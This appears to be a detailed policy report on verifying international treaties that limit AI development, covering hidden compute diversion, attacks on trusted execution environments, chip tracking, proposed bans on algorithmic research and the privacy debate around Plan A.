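Even a small gap could let an operator break a treaty. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, whose operator secretly diverts 1% of the capacity. The diverted share performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01, or 10^17, operations per second. It would reach the MIRI Agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. If the diverted capacity ran at a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about 290 days.

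The time depends on how many chips' worth of computing the operator hides, so the same percentage matters more in a larger building:

| Chips in the data centre | Hidden share | Equivalent in chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP at full speed | At 40% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 116 days | 289 days |
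| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days |

A cheater could also spread the hidden work over several sites. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that developers will be able to train one model across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten data centres that each hid 0.1% of their work would then be about as useful to the cheater as one of the same size that hid 1%.

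Random checks of the operator's logs do not solve this problem, because an inspector cannot sample a job that nobody logged. Gloria Z treats the completeness of an operator's declarations as a separate question from their accuracy and from whether the declared work follows the rules. Attestation and recomputation help with accuracy and rule-following. To judge completeness, the inspector needs an upper bound on undeclared computing, which Gloria Z counts among the problems with no settled design.

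Inspectors could still narrow the gap by comparing the declared jobs with how much computing the chips could have done in that time, and by rerunning a few jobs to catch exaggerated ones. They could also have a chip run a quick calculation on the model it supposedly holds in memory. If the operator had swapped in another model, the chip could not return the right result in time.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour limiting the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips would have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry users' text, but not the corrections to a model's weights that chips constantly exchange during training, so separate groups could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code.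 However, a single group of 128 H100s running at 40% of capacity could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months. The connection limit would prevent frontier-sized runs, but it could not enforce MIRI's low ceiling without other checks.

An attestation report can also omit important details about the program it covers. If the software's fingerprint leaves out its settings, an operator might run the approved program with the safety filter switched off. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits stressed such gaps when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service. The report also describes the software at start-up, and an attacker who breaks into the operating system later can still change files. Designers can reduce both risks by adding the settings to the fingerprint and removing every part of the operating system that the model doesn't need.

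### Chips outside the system

A chip reports only on itself, so a scheme built into chips cannot reveal a chip that sends no reports, which its owner might have bought before the treaty or smuggled in afterwards. Perfect records from a million registered chips would not rule out a warehouse full of unregistered ones. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres and large, scattered collections of chips as a separate problem from undeclared work in known data centres.

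In the MIRI Agreement, Scher and colleagues would first find existing chips, partly through intelligence work, and track new ones as they leave the factory. They would then monitor what all of these chips do. In an earlier report, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through their narrow supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect, and many small ones could work together as one large one.

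Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that a registered chip is still where it should be. Inspectors can visit the building, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the chip can exchange signed messages with servers around the world. Because signals take time to travel, the delay in the chip's replies limits how far it can be from each server. This second method needs no visit and might reveal only the chip's general location. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

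Visits could start immediately, while remote location checks need new chips or add-on processors, probably with better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so MIRI's plan relies on it at first. This weakens the privacy argument in a treaty's early years, because governments would have to wait for the less intrusive check. Still, inspectors who count chips don't read anyone's prompts. The intrusion would fall mainly on the operators and their governments, some of which would have to let foreigners into buildings also used for military work.

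### What timing, traffic and counters reveal

Encryption hides the content of a message, but an observer can still see when it was sent and how large it is. Suppose an observer sees a journalist's laptop send three megabytes at 9:14 and a server receive the same amount an instant later. They can guess that the journalist is using that server. Gloria Z warns that matching known requests to activity on a machine in this way can identify users or leak other sensitive information. Encrypted memory has a similar weakness, since an observer can see which parts a program uses and when.

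An operator who controls how requests are routed could also single out one person and send their requests to a compromised machine. Designers try to prevent this by passing requests through relays that hide who sent them. They can also record every software release in a public log, which makes it harder to give one user a special version.

A TEE does not control where an approved program sends its data. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant in a TEE rented from Amazon and confirms that exactly the right software is running. Amazon cannot read the user's prompts, but the assistant sends them to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the TEE, so Anthropic can read them even though the attestation report is correct.

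Using performance counters to catch what attestation misses might also leak secrets. These counters are registers in a processor that count events, such as the instructions it has carried out. An inspector could use them to look for undeclared work, which could help close the 1% gap. If a chip had supposedly done light work but its counters recorded heavy use, the operator would have to explain the difference. However, some programs carry out different operations depending on the secret data they process, so the counts can reveal that data. Gloria Z cites attacks called CounterSEVeillance, which exposed secrets from a TEE in this way.

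Less frequent readings might reduce the conflict. An operator who diverts 1% of 10,000 chips needs months to reach the ceiling, so daily totals could be enough for an inspector, and they reveal much less about any single request than continuous readings do. But the totals, and the estimate of what the declared jobs should have used, would have to be accurate to better than 1%. Power meters and network measurements can also provide totals, although Gloria Z is unsure how detailed these could be.

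### Security breaks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken the leading commercial TEEs since the autumn of 2025. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. An attacker who already controlled the computer's operating system needed about three minutes of physical access to the hardware. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's graphics chips were affected because their attestation relies on protected virtual machines that run on Intel and AMD processors.

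Several more attacks followed in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, which let a dishonest cloud company read protected memory on AMD processors and forge attestation reports without physical access. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack from September that needs brief physical access and equipment costing under $200. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two more from November.

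| Attack | Chips | Exposed hidden data? | Allowed false reports? | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel, AMD, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Control of the operating system and brief physical access |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD | Yes | Yes | No physical access |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel, AMD | Yes, on Intel | Yes, on Intel | Control of the server's software and brief physical access |
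| Skyfall (November 2026) | AMD | Yes | No | Control of the hypervisor |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD | Yes | Yes | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, and a device such as a graphics card |

Attackers can also interfere with a protected machine without reading its data. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German information security research centre CISPA, describes a flaw that allows this in AMD processors from Zen 1 through Zen 5.

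Another weakness is in the connection between a user and a TEE. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a user's app could check a genuine machine's report and then unknowingly send its data to a compromised one. The protocol checks what software is running but not where, and an inspector needs to know both. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none fixed the problem. The flaw affects WhatsApp's private AI service, one of the commercial designs that inspectors might copy.

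The manufacturers' replies depended mostly on whether an attack required physical access. After TEE.fail, AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, said it planned no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025), in *TEE.fail*, kept to the same position. AMD did fix Fabricked, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware from November and December 2025 for its main server processors. The Hacker News reported that AMD has listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and plans further firmware for November and December. AMD has made one exception for physical attacks, providing fixes for a flaw disclosed in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) that attackers can exploit only with physical access.

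Cloud companies can deter physical attacks with locked cages and cameras. Under a treaty, the building's owner is the suspect, so inspectors could post their own guards and cameras. This would make attacks like TEE.fail and DDRop much riskier for a cheater. But cameras would not detect Fabricked or Skyfall, because those attacks work through software.

Fixes also take time to reach every machine, and a cheater may not need long. If an operator could forge the reports of all 10,000 chips in a data centre, a training run on them would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Gloria Z recommends treating any unpatched machine as insecure as soon as the flaw becomes known. For a treaty, that could mean switching off whole data centres, or relying on other checks, until operators had updated the machines.

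Gloria Z nevertheless considers the flaws fixable. Complex systems always have bugs, and years of deliberate attacks by friendly researchers can make a design stronger. AI that is good at finding flaws makes the task harder but also speeds up repairs. Mior is a reason for caution, though, because some of the same researchers had already broken the same start-up process twice, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop the new attack. Regular patches may be enough for a cloud customer, but the parties to a treaty need to be confident that no state is hiding a flaw that nobody else has found.

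### Who holds the root keys

The certificates behind an attestation report lead back to a root key that the chip's manufacturer holds. Anyone with that key could sign a valid report for any software without owning a chip. They could use such a report to deceive an inspector about a training run or to get a user's phone to send private data to an unprotected computer.

The signing keys for the main commercial TEEs belong to AMD, Intel and Nvidia, all based in California. China would have to accept these companies' signatures as evidence about American data centres, even though the American government might pressure them. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese data centres if Huawei held the keys to the chips there. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable, and calls trust in their keys the biggest open question.

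Outsiders have to trust a chip's maker partly because they cannot examine the chip fully. Manufacturers keep their designs and production methods secret. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can feasibly check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip, since the methods that might do so would destroy it. A manufacturer could let an auditor watch production, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

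Open chip designs would help with part of this. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security components, and some are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. A government that found no backdoors in such a design would still need to know that the factory had built that design and added nothing. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an unsolved research problem.

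Another option is to accept a report only if it is signed with both an American and a Chinese key, so that neither country could forge one alone. Requiring both keys would protect against a dishonest manufacturer but not against flaws like Mior, where the chip itself signs a false description of its software. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny random differences in each chip's silicon, so that the manufacturer doesn't have to create the key. Someone would still have to confirm that the key came from a genuine chip.

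Companies that sell private AI services have commercial reasons to pay for some of this work, because their customers also want proof. But they gain little from defending their products against a hostile state, as Gloria Z acknowledges, so governments would probably have to fund that part.

### How long verification would take to build

Harack and colleagues estimate that governments could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They compare several kinds of agreement, using five years of work as the benchmark:

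| Agreement | Could governments verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips with another country | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

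Governments could therefore verify some forms of benefit-sharing before they could verify a halt. Sharing chips faces political limits because the sending country must be willing to risk the recipient misusing them.

The estimate for data centres depends on several conditions. In one scheme, governments would have to develop single-purpose verification hardware, install it in data centres, and jointly build and guard a neutral data centre where computers could check sensitive records without either side reading them. Inspectors would examine the hardware at every relevant site and monitor it continuously, and the whole system would have to be secure enough to resist attacks by other states. Harack and colleagues stress that AI computing will remain largely unverifiable unless governments have the political will to build such a system.

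Their other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. They suppose that algorithms may improve quickly and that a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. But the estimate still depends on engineers solving open problems. Harack and colleagues call for research into whether confidential computing, the commercial use of TEEs, can withstand extremely sophisticated attacks. The breaks of 2025 and 2026 suggest that it cannot yet.

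The estimate therefore doesn't rest on TEEs alone. New security features inside AI chips would take years to spread and might require the cooperation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Separate devices, such as monitors on network cables, might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Rivals could make them together in older factories, because the devices don't need the most advanced chips. Harack and colleagues admit that the cost and difficulty of using them at scale are uncertain. They suggest running TEEs and network monitors in parallel, so that the monitors would keep working if a TEE were broken.

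Scher and Thiergart also expect most verification methods to need years of research. But they think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, the proposed guard processor for AI chips, in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Governments that needed a treaty sooner could, in their view, probably still verify it if they accepted more physical access. Baker and colleagues find that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation. A treaty signed in the next year or two would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, cameras and interviews.

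## Monitoring of researchers and home computers

Under a halt, governments would also have to search for unregistered chips and check what researchers are working on. Chips cannot do this monitoring, and both tasks involve watching people. The MIRI Agreement restricts research partly so that governments never have to monitor home computers.

### The search for existing chips

Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters, which could reach the treaty's training ceiling fastest and are the easiest to find. Smaller ones would take longer and call for different methods:

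| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Most useful methods within a country |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | Day 1 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, buying or housing chips, sting operations, watching the black market |
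| 16 | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, buying or housing chips, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 1 | Never | None |

Satellite images don't help with small clusters. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so sixteen of them would hardly stand out in an office building. To find clusters of that size, the authorities would pose as buyers or sellers of chips and watch repair shops and smuggling networks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. They also propose that governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case buyers combine their chips later. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find, and chose the limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

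A government that suspected a hidden cluster abroad could request a short-notice inspection. The United States and China would both have to approve it, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. Inspectors could report only what concerned the treaty. However, the treaty's technical body would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. If a technician in Brazil reported a local company, the body would try to protect the technician's identity, but both governments would learn about the company.

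### Why the limit would shrink towards home computers

As algorithms improve, the treaty's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to keep catching the same training runs. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the limit after t years would have to be 16 / r^t chips. It would reach a single chip after log 16 / log r years, which is about 2.5 years when r = 3.

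MIRI estimates that an H100 equals 3 to 10 typical home computers, so the limit would reach home computers one to two years later, or about 3.5 to 4.6 years after the treaty began. A home computer could then do what a cluster slightly larger than a university laboratory's can do today. The treaty's designers want to monitor anything larger than that, but reaching the limit doesn't mean that a home computer could train a superintelligence.

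Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". Governments would not need to monitor them if the amount of computing needed to develop advanced AI stopped falling, so Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research that reduces it.

Most newer estimates are higher than threefold, but they vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling prices of openly released models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of equal ability directly and finds 2- to 400-fold falls a year, with a median of around 10, but calls this method quite unreliable.

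MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several test scores, it fits a line through the successive models that reached the score with less computation than any earlier model had. The computation needed falls by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 by a weighted average. Taking other studies into account, the post estimates a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% range of 2 to 50.

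At the low end is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), whose experiments imply about 2.2 times a year at the scale of 10^23 FLOP, by Epoch AI's account. The formula above turns these rates into dates:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | From 16 chips to one | From 16 chips to a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 3.5 years | 4.8 to 6.3 years |
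| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| MIRI | 20 times | 11 months | 1.3 to 1.7 years |

The 2024 estimate is lower partly because it covers only the first stage of training and ends in 2023. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that newer models save computing in training by using more of it to answer each question. The critic still thought a threefold fall was too low an estimate, and expected a fall of about 13-fold over the following year.

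All these dates assume that research would continue under a halt as it does now. A ceiling on training might slow it even without a research ban, because some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from developers using a few old ones at ever larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured gains would have been much smaller without growth in computing.

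But a ceiling would not stop every improvement. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the computing. The MIRI Agreement would leave today's strongest models in service, so people could still use them to train smaller ones.

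Averages also hide sudden jumps. By the 2024 estimate, the Transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such discovery would immediately reduce the limit from 16 chips to about two. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a 2025 finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. Scher and colleagues worry that such a discovery would give governments little warning, and that a different approach to AI might need far less computing from the start. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that breakthroughs that work with much less computing than the frontier uses have been rare.

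### What the research ban covers

Article VIII of the MIRI Agreement restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers ways to train AI on scattered machines, better AI chips and better methods of manufacturing them. Research on consumer hardware could fall under it too, if the hardware became good at training AI. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring.

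Governments would have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Suppose a doctoral student working on medical images discovers a way to train any AI model with a tenth of the usual computing power. The student could not publish the method, and the supervisor could not teach it. Article IX would also require the student's country to have a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

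Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Broader definitions include many more people. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, the main hardware companies employ around a million, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

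Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers while the home government watched for misconduct. They could also track where people who used to do restricted research now work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from banned ones. Inspectors of permitted training runs would look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

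Whistleblowers and their families would receive asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. Intelligence agencies would look for violations that whistleblowers did not report. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

*Why a research ban?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but argues that outlawing publication would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the others. The remaining 0.1% of the 70,000 conference attendees would be 70 people. But the police wouldn't know in advance which 70, so they would have to collect information about many law-abiding researchers to find them.

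Privacy-preserving verification offers little help here, because an interviewer has to hear a person's answers, whereas an inspector can check a training run from its hashes alone. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention, and that checking compliance with the ban would need constant adjustment. The ban would thus spare the owners of home computers by monitoring a smaller group much more closely.

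### Plan A's alternative: publish the research

Plan A would make AI research public instead of suppressing it. In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the AI Futures Project recommends "total research transparency", which would require frontier developers to reveal nearly all of their algorithms, code and experiments. Only the model weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret, even from the companies' own researchers.

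Frontier research would take place in special data centres, and a public log would record how researchers used the machines there. Anyone could request information from the internal records, or rent computing power and run experiments on unfinished models. To protect the model weights, the centres would send out no more than about one megabyte of data per second and copy all of it to a public database. At that speed, a thief would need at least 12 days to copy a one-terabyte model.

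The AI Futures Project gives two main reasons for this openness. First, governments now rely on advice from the companies they regulate to decide which methods are safe, whereas outside scientists could check published research and catch mistakes. Second, openness would make it harder for a company or government to abuse its power, for example by secretly training an AI to serve its own interests. The project adds that companies would have less reason to race, since competitors would see each discovery immediately.

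An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, supports the idea in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to justify each question it asked AI companies for a risk report, and for months only a small group could discuss the answers. But the employee also calls total transparency "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

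Openness also helps anyone who is building AI in secret. The AI Futures Project compares three versions and makes very rough guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak:

| Version | Conditions for researchers | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total transparency | Their work is public | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | They work inside a secure site and can go home; auditors release edited reports | 47% |
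| Algorithmic security | They stay at the data centre and cannot send information out | 14% |

Keeping most discoveries secret would require confining the people who make them. The project accepts leaks because it considers bad regulation more dangerous than secret projects. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued earlier, according to a summary in Future of Life Institute material, that openness about technical work can intensify a race in the long term.

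Under Plan A, the participating governments would still limit the pace of algorithmic progress and could ban a line of research after seeing it. In the plan's story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning on the job, and governments argue over whether to allow it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes.

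Some critics of Plan A want governments to punish researchers for sharing new methods, even with one another. They argue that otherwise someone will publish an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and limits on data centres would then achieve little. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly argues that hardware controls assume powerful AI needs a lot of computing, and may fail if models get smaller and training spreads out. But a publication ban would leave any such algorithm with the governments that enforce the ban. If the United States and China both had it, neither could easily check whether the other was secretly using it.

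### Plan A's limits on consumer hardware

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, describes Plan A, which mainly regulates specialised AI chips but has a fallback for ordinary ones. According to Plan A, training one frontier model would take an estimated 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret today.

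If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, require that new chips be unable to train AI, or do both. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at today's growth rates, or sooner if AI speeds up the economy. Buyers would pay more but would not need a licence, and nobody would inspect the computers they already own.

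The margin depends on algorithms as well as hardware. If the computing needed to match today's frontier models kept falling threefold a year, 0.5 to 1% of the world's devices could train such a model after about two years. Plan A therefore relies on its limits on algorithmic progress to keep consumer hardware safe to ignore. It can also allow more home computing than the MIRI Agreement because it targets frontier training runs, which are far above the agreement's ceiling.

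### Free speech and the "born secret" precedent

A ban on publishing or teaching a mathematical method directly restricts speech because of what other people might do with the method. It would also affect scientists who obey it. A researcher who cannot tell in advance whether a result will count as banned may avoid the whole subject, and students may never learn enough about it to question the rules. The AI Futures Project's case for openness supports this objection, because outsiders can't check whether the government is right about a method's dangers if the evidence is secret.

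Scher and colleagues point to the "born secret" doctrine in American nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. This applies even to someone who works it out without access to government documents. A 1954 revision let private companies have some of the information so they could build a civilian nuclear industry.

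The courts have not settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months, but the government dropped the case as moot after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the First Amendment question. The law is still in force and advocates of a research ban can cite it, but no final judgment has upheld it.

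American controls on cryptography are a closer parallel to AI, because they covered mathematical ideas that private researchers developed and that had many civilian uses. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption techniques as military goods and restricted their export. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can also forbid inventors to disclose their inventions or even use them, and it has issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. These cases show that a democracy can restrict mathematics for decades, but also that it may later ease the restrictions. A halt would have to keep its restrictions in place for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous.

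The AI ban would go further than these precedents in some ways. Nuclear secrecy began inside a government project, whereas thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to build advanced AI. Article VIII would also forbid some research altogether, even if the researcher kept the results secret. Scher and colleagues mention a gentler precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to voluntary guidelines ruling out some especially dangerous DNA experiments. But voluntary rules would not bind a company or government that wanted to continue.

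Scher and colleagues reply that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that this ban would be narrow and would still allow work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and robots for specific tasks. They hope it would do negligible harm outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use them and control by several countries.

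The ban would be hard to keep narrow, because general methods often come out of work on specific applications. The Transformer came from research on machine translation, which looked like a specialised task in 2017. Officials would therefore also need to watch permitted projects, and the MIRI Agreement provides for auditors in projects that resemble banned ones.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the same 2025 book, would also let the head of the enforcement agency change the definition of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. A researcher could thus start a project legally and find a few weeks later that continuing it was a crime.

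## How civil-liberties critics answer the privacy argument

The most detailed public debate over whether AI verification amounts to surveillance followed the publication of Plan A in July 2026. Plan A would slow AI development rather than stop it, but like a halt, it would put most of the world's AI chips under inspection. Its supporters and critics responded to each other's arguments, so their exchange shows how far the privacy argument persuades people who worry about state power.

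### Chip regulation as ordinary regulation

Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, defended it on Astral Codex Ten against people who had called it a "global panopticon". He began by describing its rules. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would need strong defences against hackers. Any data centre that trained AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it ran the code it claimed. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips through software in them.

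Alexander compares this with the American rules for Xanax, an addictive sedative. Factories and pharmacies that handle the drug also register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure. Pharmacies enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Doctors and patients find the rules exasperating, but most other people never notice them, and a month's supply costs $14. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent and move the chip industry from the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile for regulatory burden. His first estimate was the 75th percentile, but a chip expert he consulted said the 95th.

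In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives another reason to expect narrow rules. He says about 99% of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare, so inspectors could concentrate on those. The verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Companies would publish their research but keep customers' conversations private, and each country would regulate its own companies.

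Alexander also argues that much of what the critics fear already happens. In January 2026 the Trump administration told chipmakers to check their customers' identities as banks do, to certify how well those customers guard the chips, and to send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. He doesn't recall any of Plan A's critics objecting. AI companies also read some private conversations. For example, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Plan A, by contrast, asks consumer AI services not to keep conversations.

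One weakness of the comparison with Xanax is that a data centre handles users' conversations, while a drug factory inspector learns nothing about what patients tell their doctors. Anyone checking the data centre's work must either read those conversations or have a reliable way to check them without reading them. Several of Alexander's readers also rejected his appeal to existing surveillance because they oppose the bank checks too.

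Other readers objected to Plan A's fallback for home computers, under which manufacturers might have to make chips that can't train AI. Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that could do one but not the other would have to be worse at ordinary work or contain a mechanism that checks what its owner is doing. Defenders replied that AI chips have much larger multiplication circuits and faster memory, which makes them far quicker at training. Critics answered that once a law defined an "AI chip", manufacturers would design products just outside the definition and officials would have to widen it.

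Alexander concedes that Plan A would restrict freedom in one large way, by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private machine. He doubts that companies will keep giving such models away once training costs billions of dollars, and Plan A would make companies publish their research instead. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's computing power. But Alexander fears that a less idealistic government would pass the ban without the duty to publish. Critics of the privacy argument similarly fear that governments will keep the controls that come with verification but drop the protections.

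### Network taps and deleted conversations

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* applies this fear to Plan A's monitoring. As the critic describes the plan, nearly all AI computing would take place where governments could read the traffic through optical taps on the cables. By the 2030s people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so reading that traffic would give governments access to almost everything. The critic compares it to letting the government read every file on your computer.

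Plan A's answer is zero data retention, a rule that a service must not store its users' prompts. The critic calls this protection thin, because the plan would cap how much computing could operate under it:

| Treatment of users' data | Worldwide cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if all caps are reached |
|---|---|---|
| No retention | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
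| No promise to delete | 100 billion | 99.9% |

Even the smallest allowance would cover a good deal of ordinary chat. At the rate Cankaya assumes, 100,000 chips would answer 8.5 billion requests a day, about one for each person on Earth. But the critic notes that only comparatively weak models could run this way, and an AI agent working all day for a business makes far more requests than a person chatting.

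Some kind of cap is hard to avoid, because deletion conflicts with one of the main ways to verify an agreement. Inspectors can rerun sampled requests, as in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, only if the operator has kept the text. As a service deletes more conversations, inspectors can check less of its work this way. Under the MIRI Agreement, even Plan A's smallest allowance would be too large unless something else stopped those chips from training.

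Foreign inspectors would see only hashes and verdicts, so the greater danger is the operator's own government. It could order the operator to hand over the stored conversations, or connect a recorder to the cable in place of the hashing device. The critic points out that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop the United States or China from leaving the agreement, but nothing comparable to make either honour the promise to delete the conversations.

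A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse without a deal. The project compares Plan A, the negotiated slowdown it recommends, with Plan B, in which the United States sabotages its rivals, Plan C, in which it uses its lead to be somewhat more cautious, and Plan D, an open race. Under Plan A, more companies and countries would have leading AI systems and the public could see how developers trained them, so it would be harder for any one government to abuse its power over AI. The member conceded that there is a serious case that Plan S, a near-total stop, would be less frightening. If so, the surveillance objection is weaker against a full halt than against Plan A, though a full halt would probably also restrict research.

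The same member offered to drop the ban on open-weight models and to let much more computing run without data retention, saying that Plan A would still work reasonably well. This is a substantial concession, but another participant warned that terrorists could use open models to engineer pandemics. The member agreed that this would probably happen eventually and hoped that better defences would prevent the worst.

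Some participants defended the plan by noting that the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with any AI that runs on a large company's servers. Another replied that the government currently needs a good reason to suspect wrongdoing before it can compel a company to hand over records. If it misstates its reasons, it has to deceive a third party. Direct access to the hardware would remove that obstacle.

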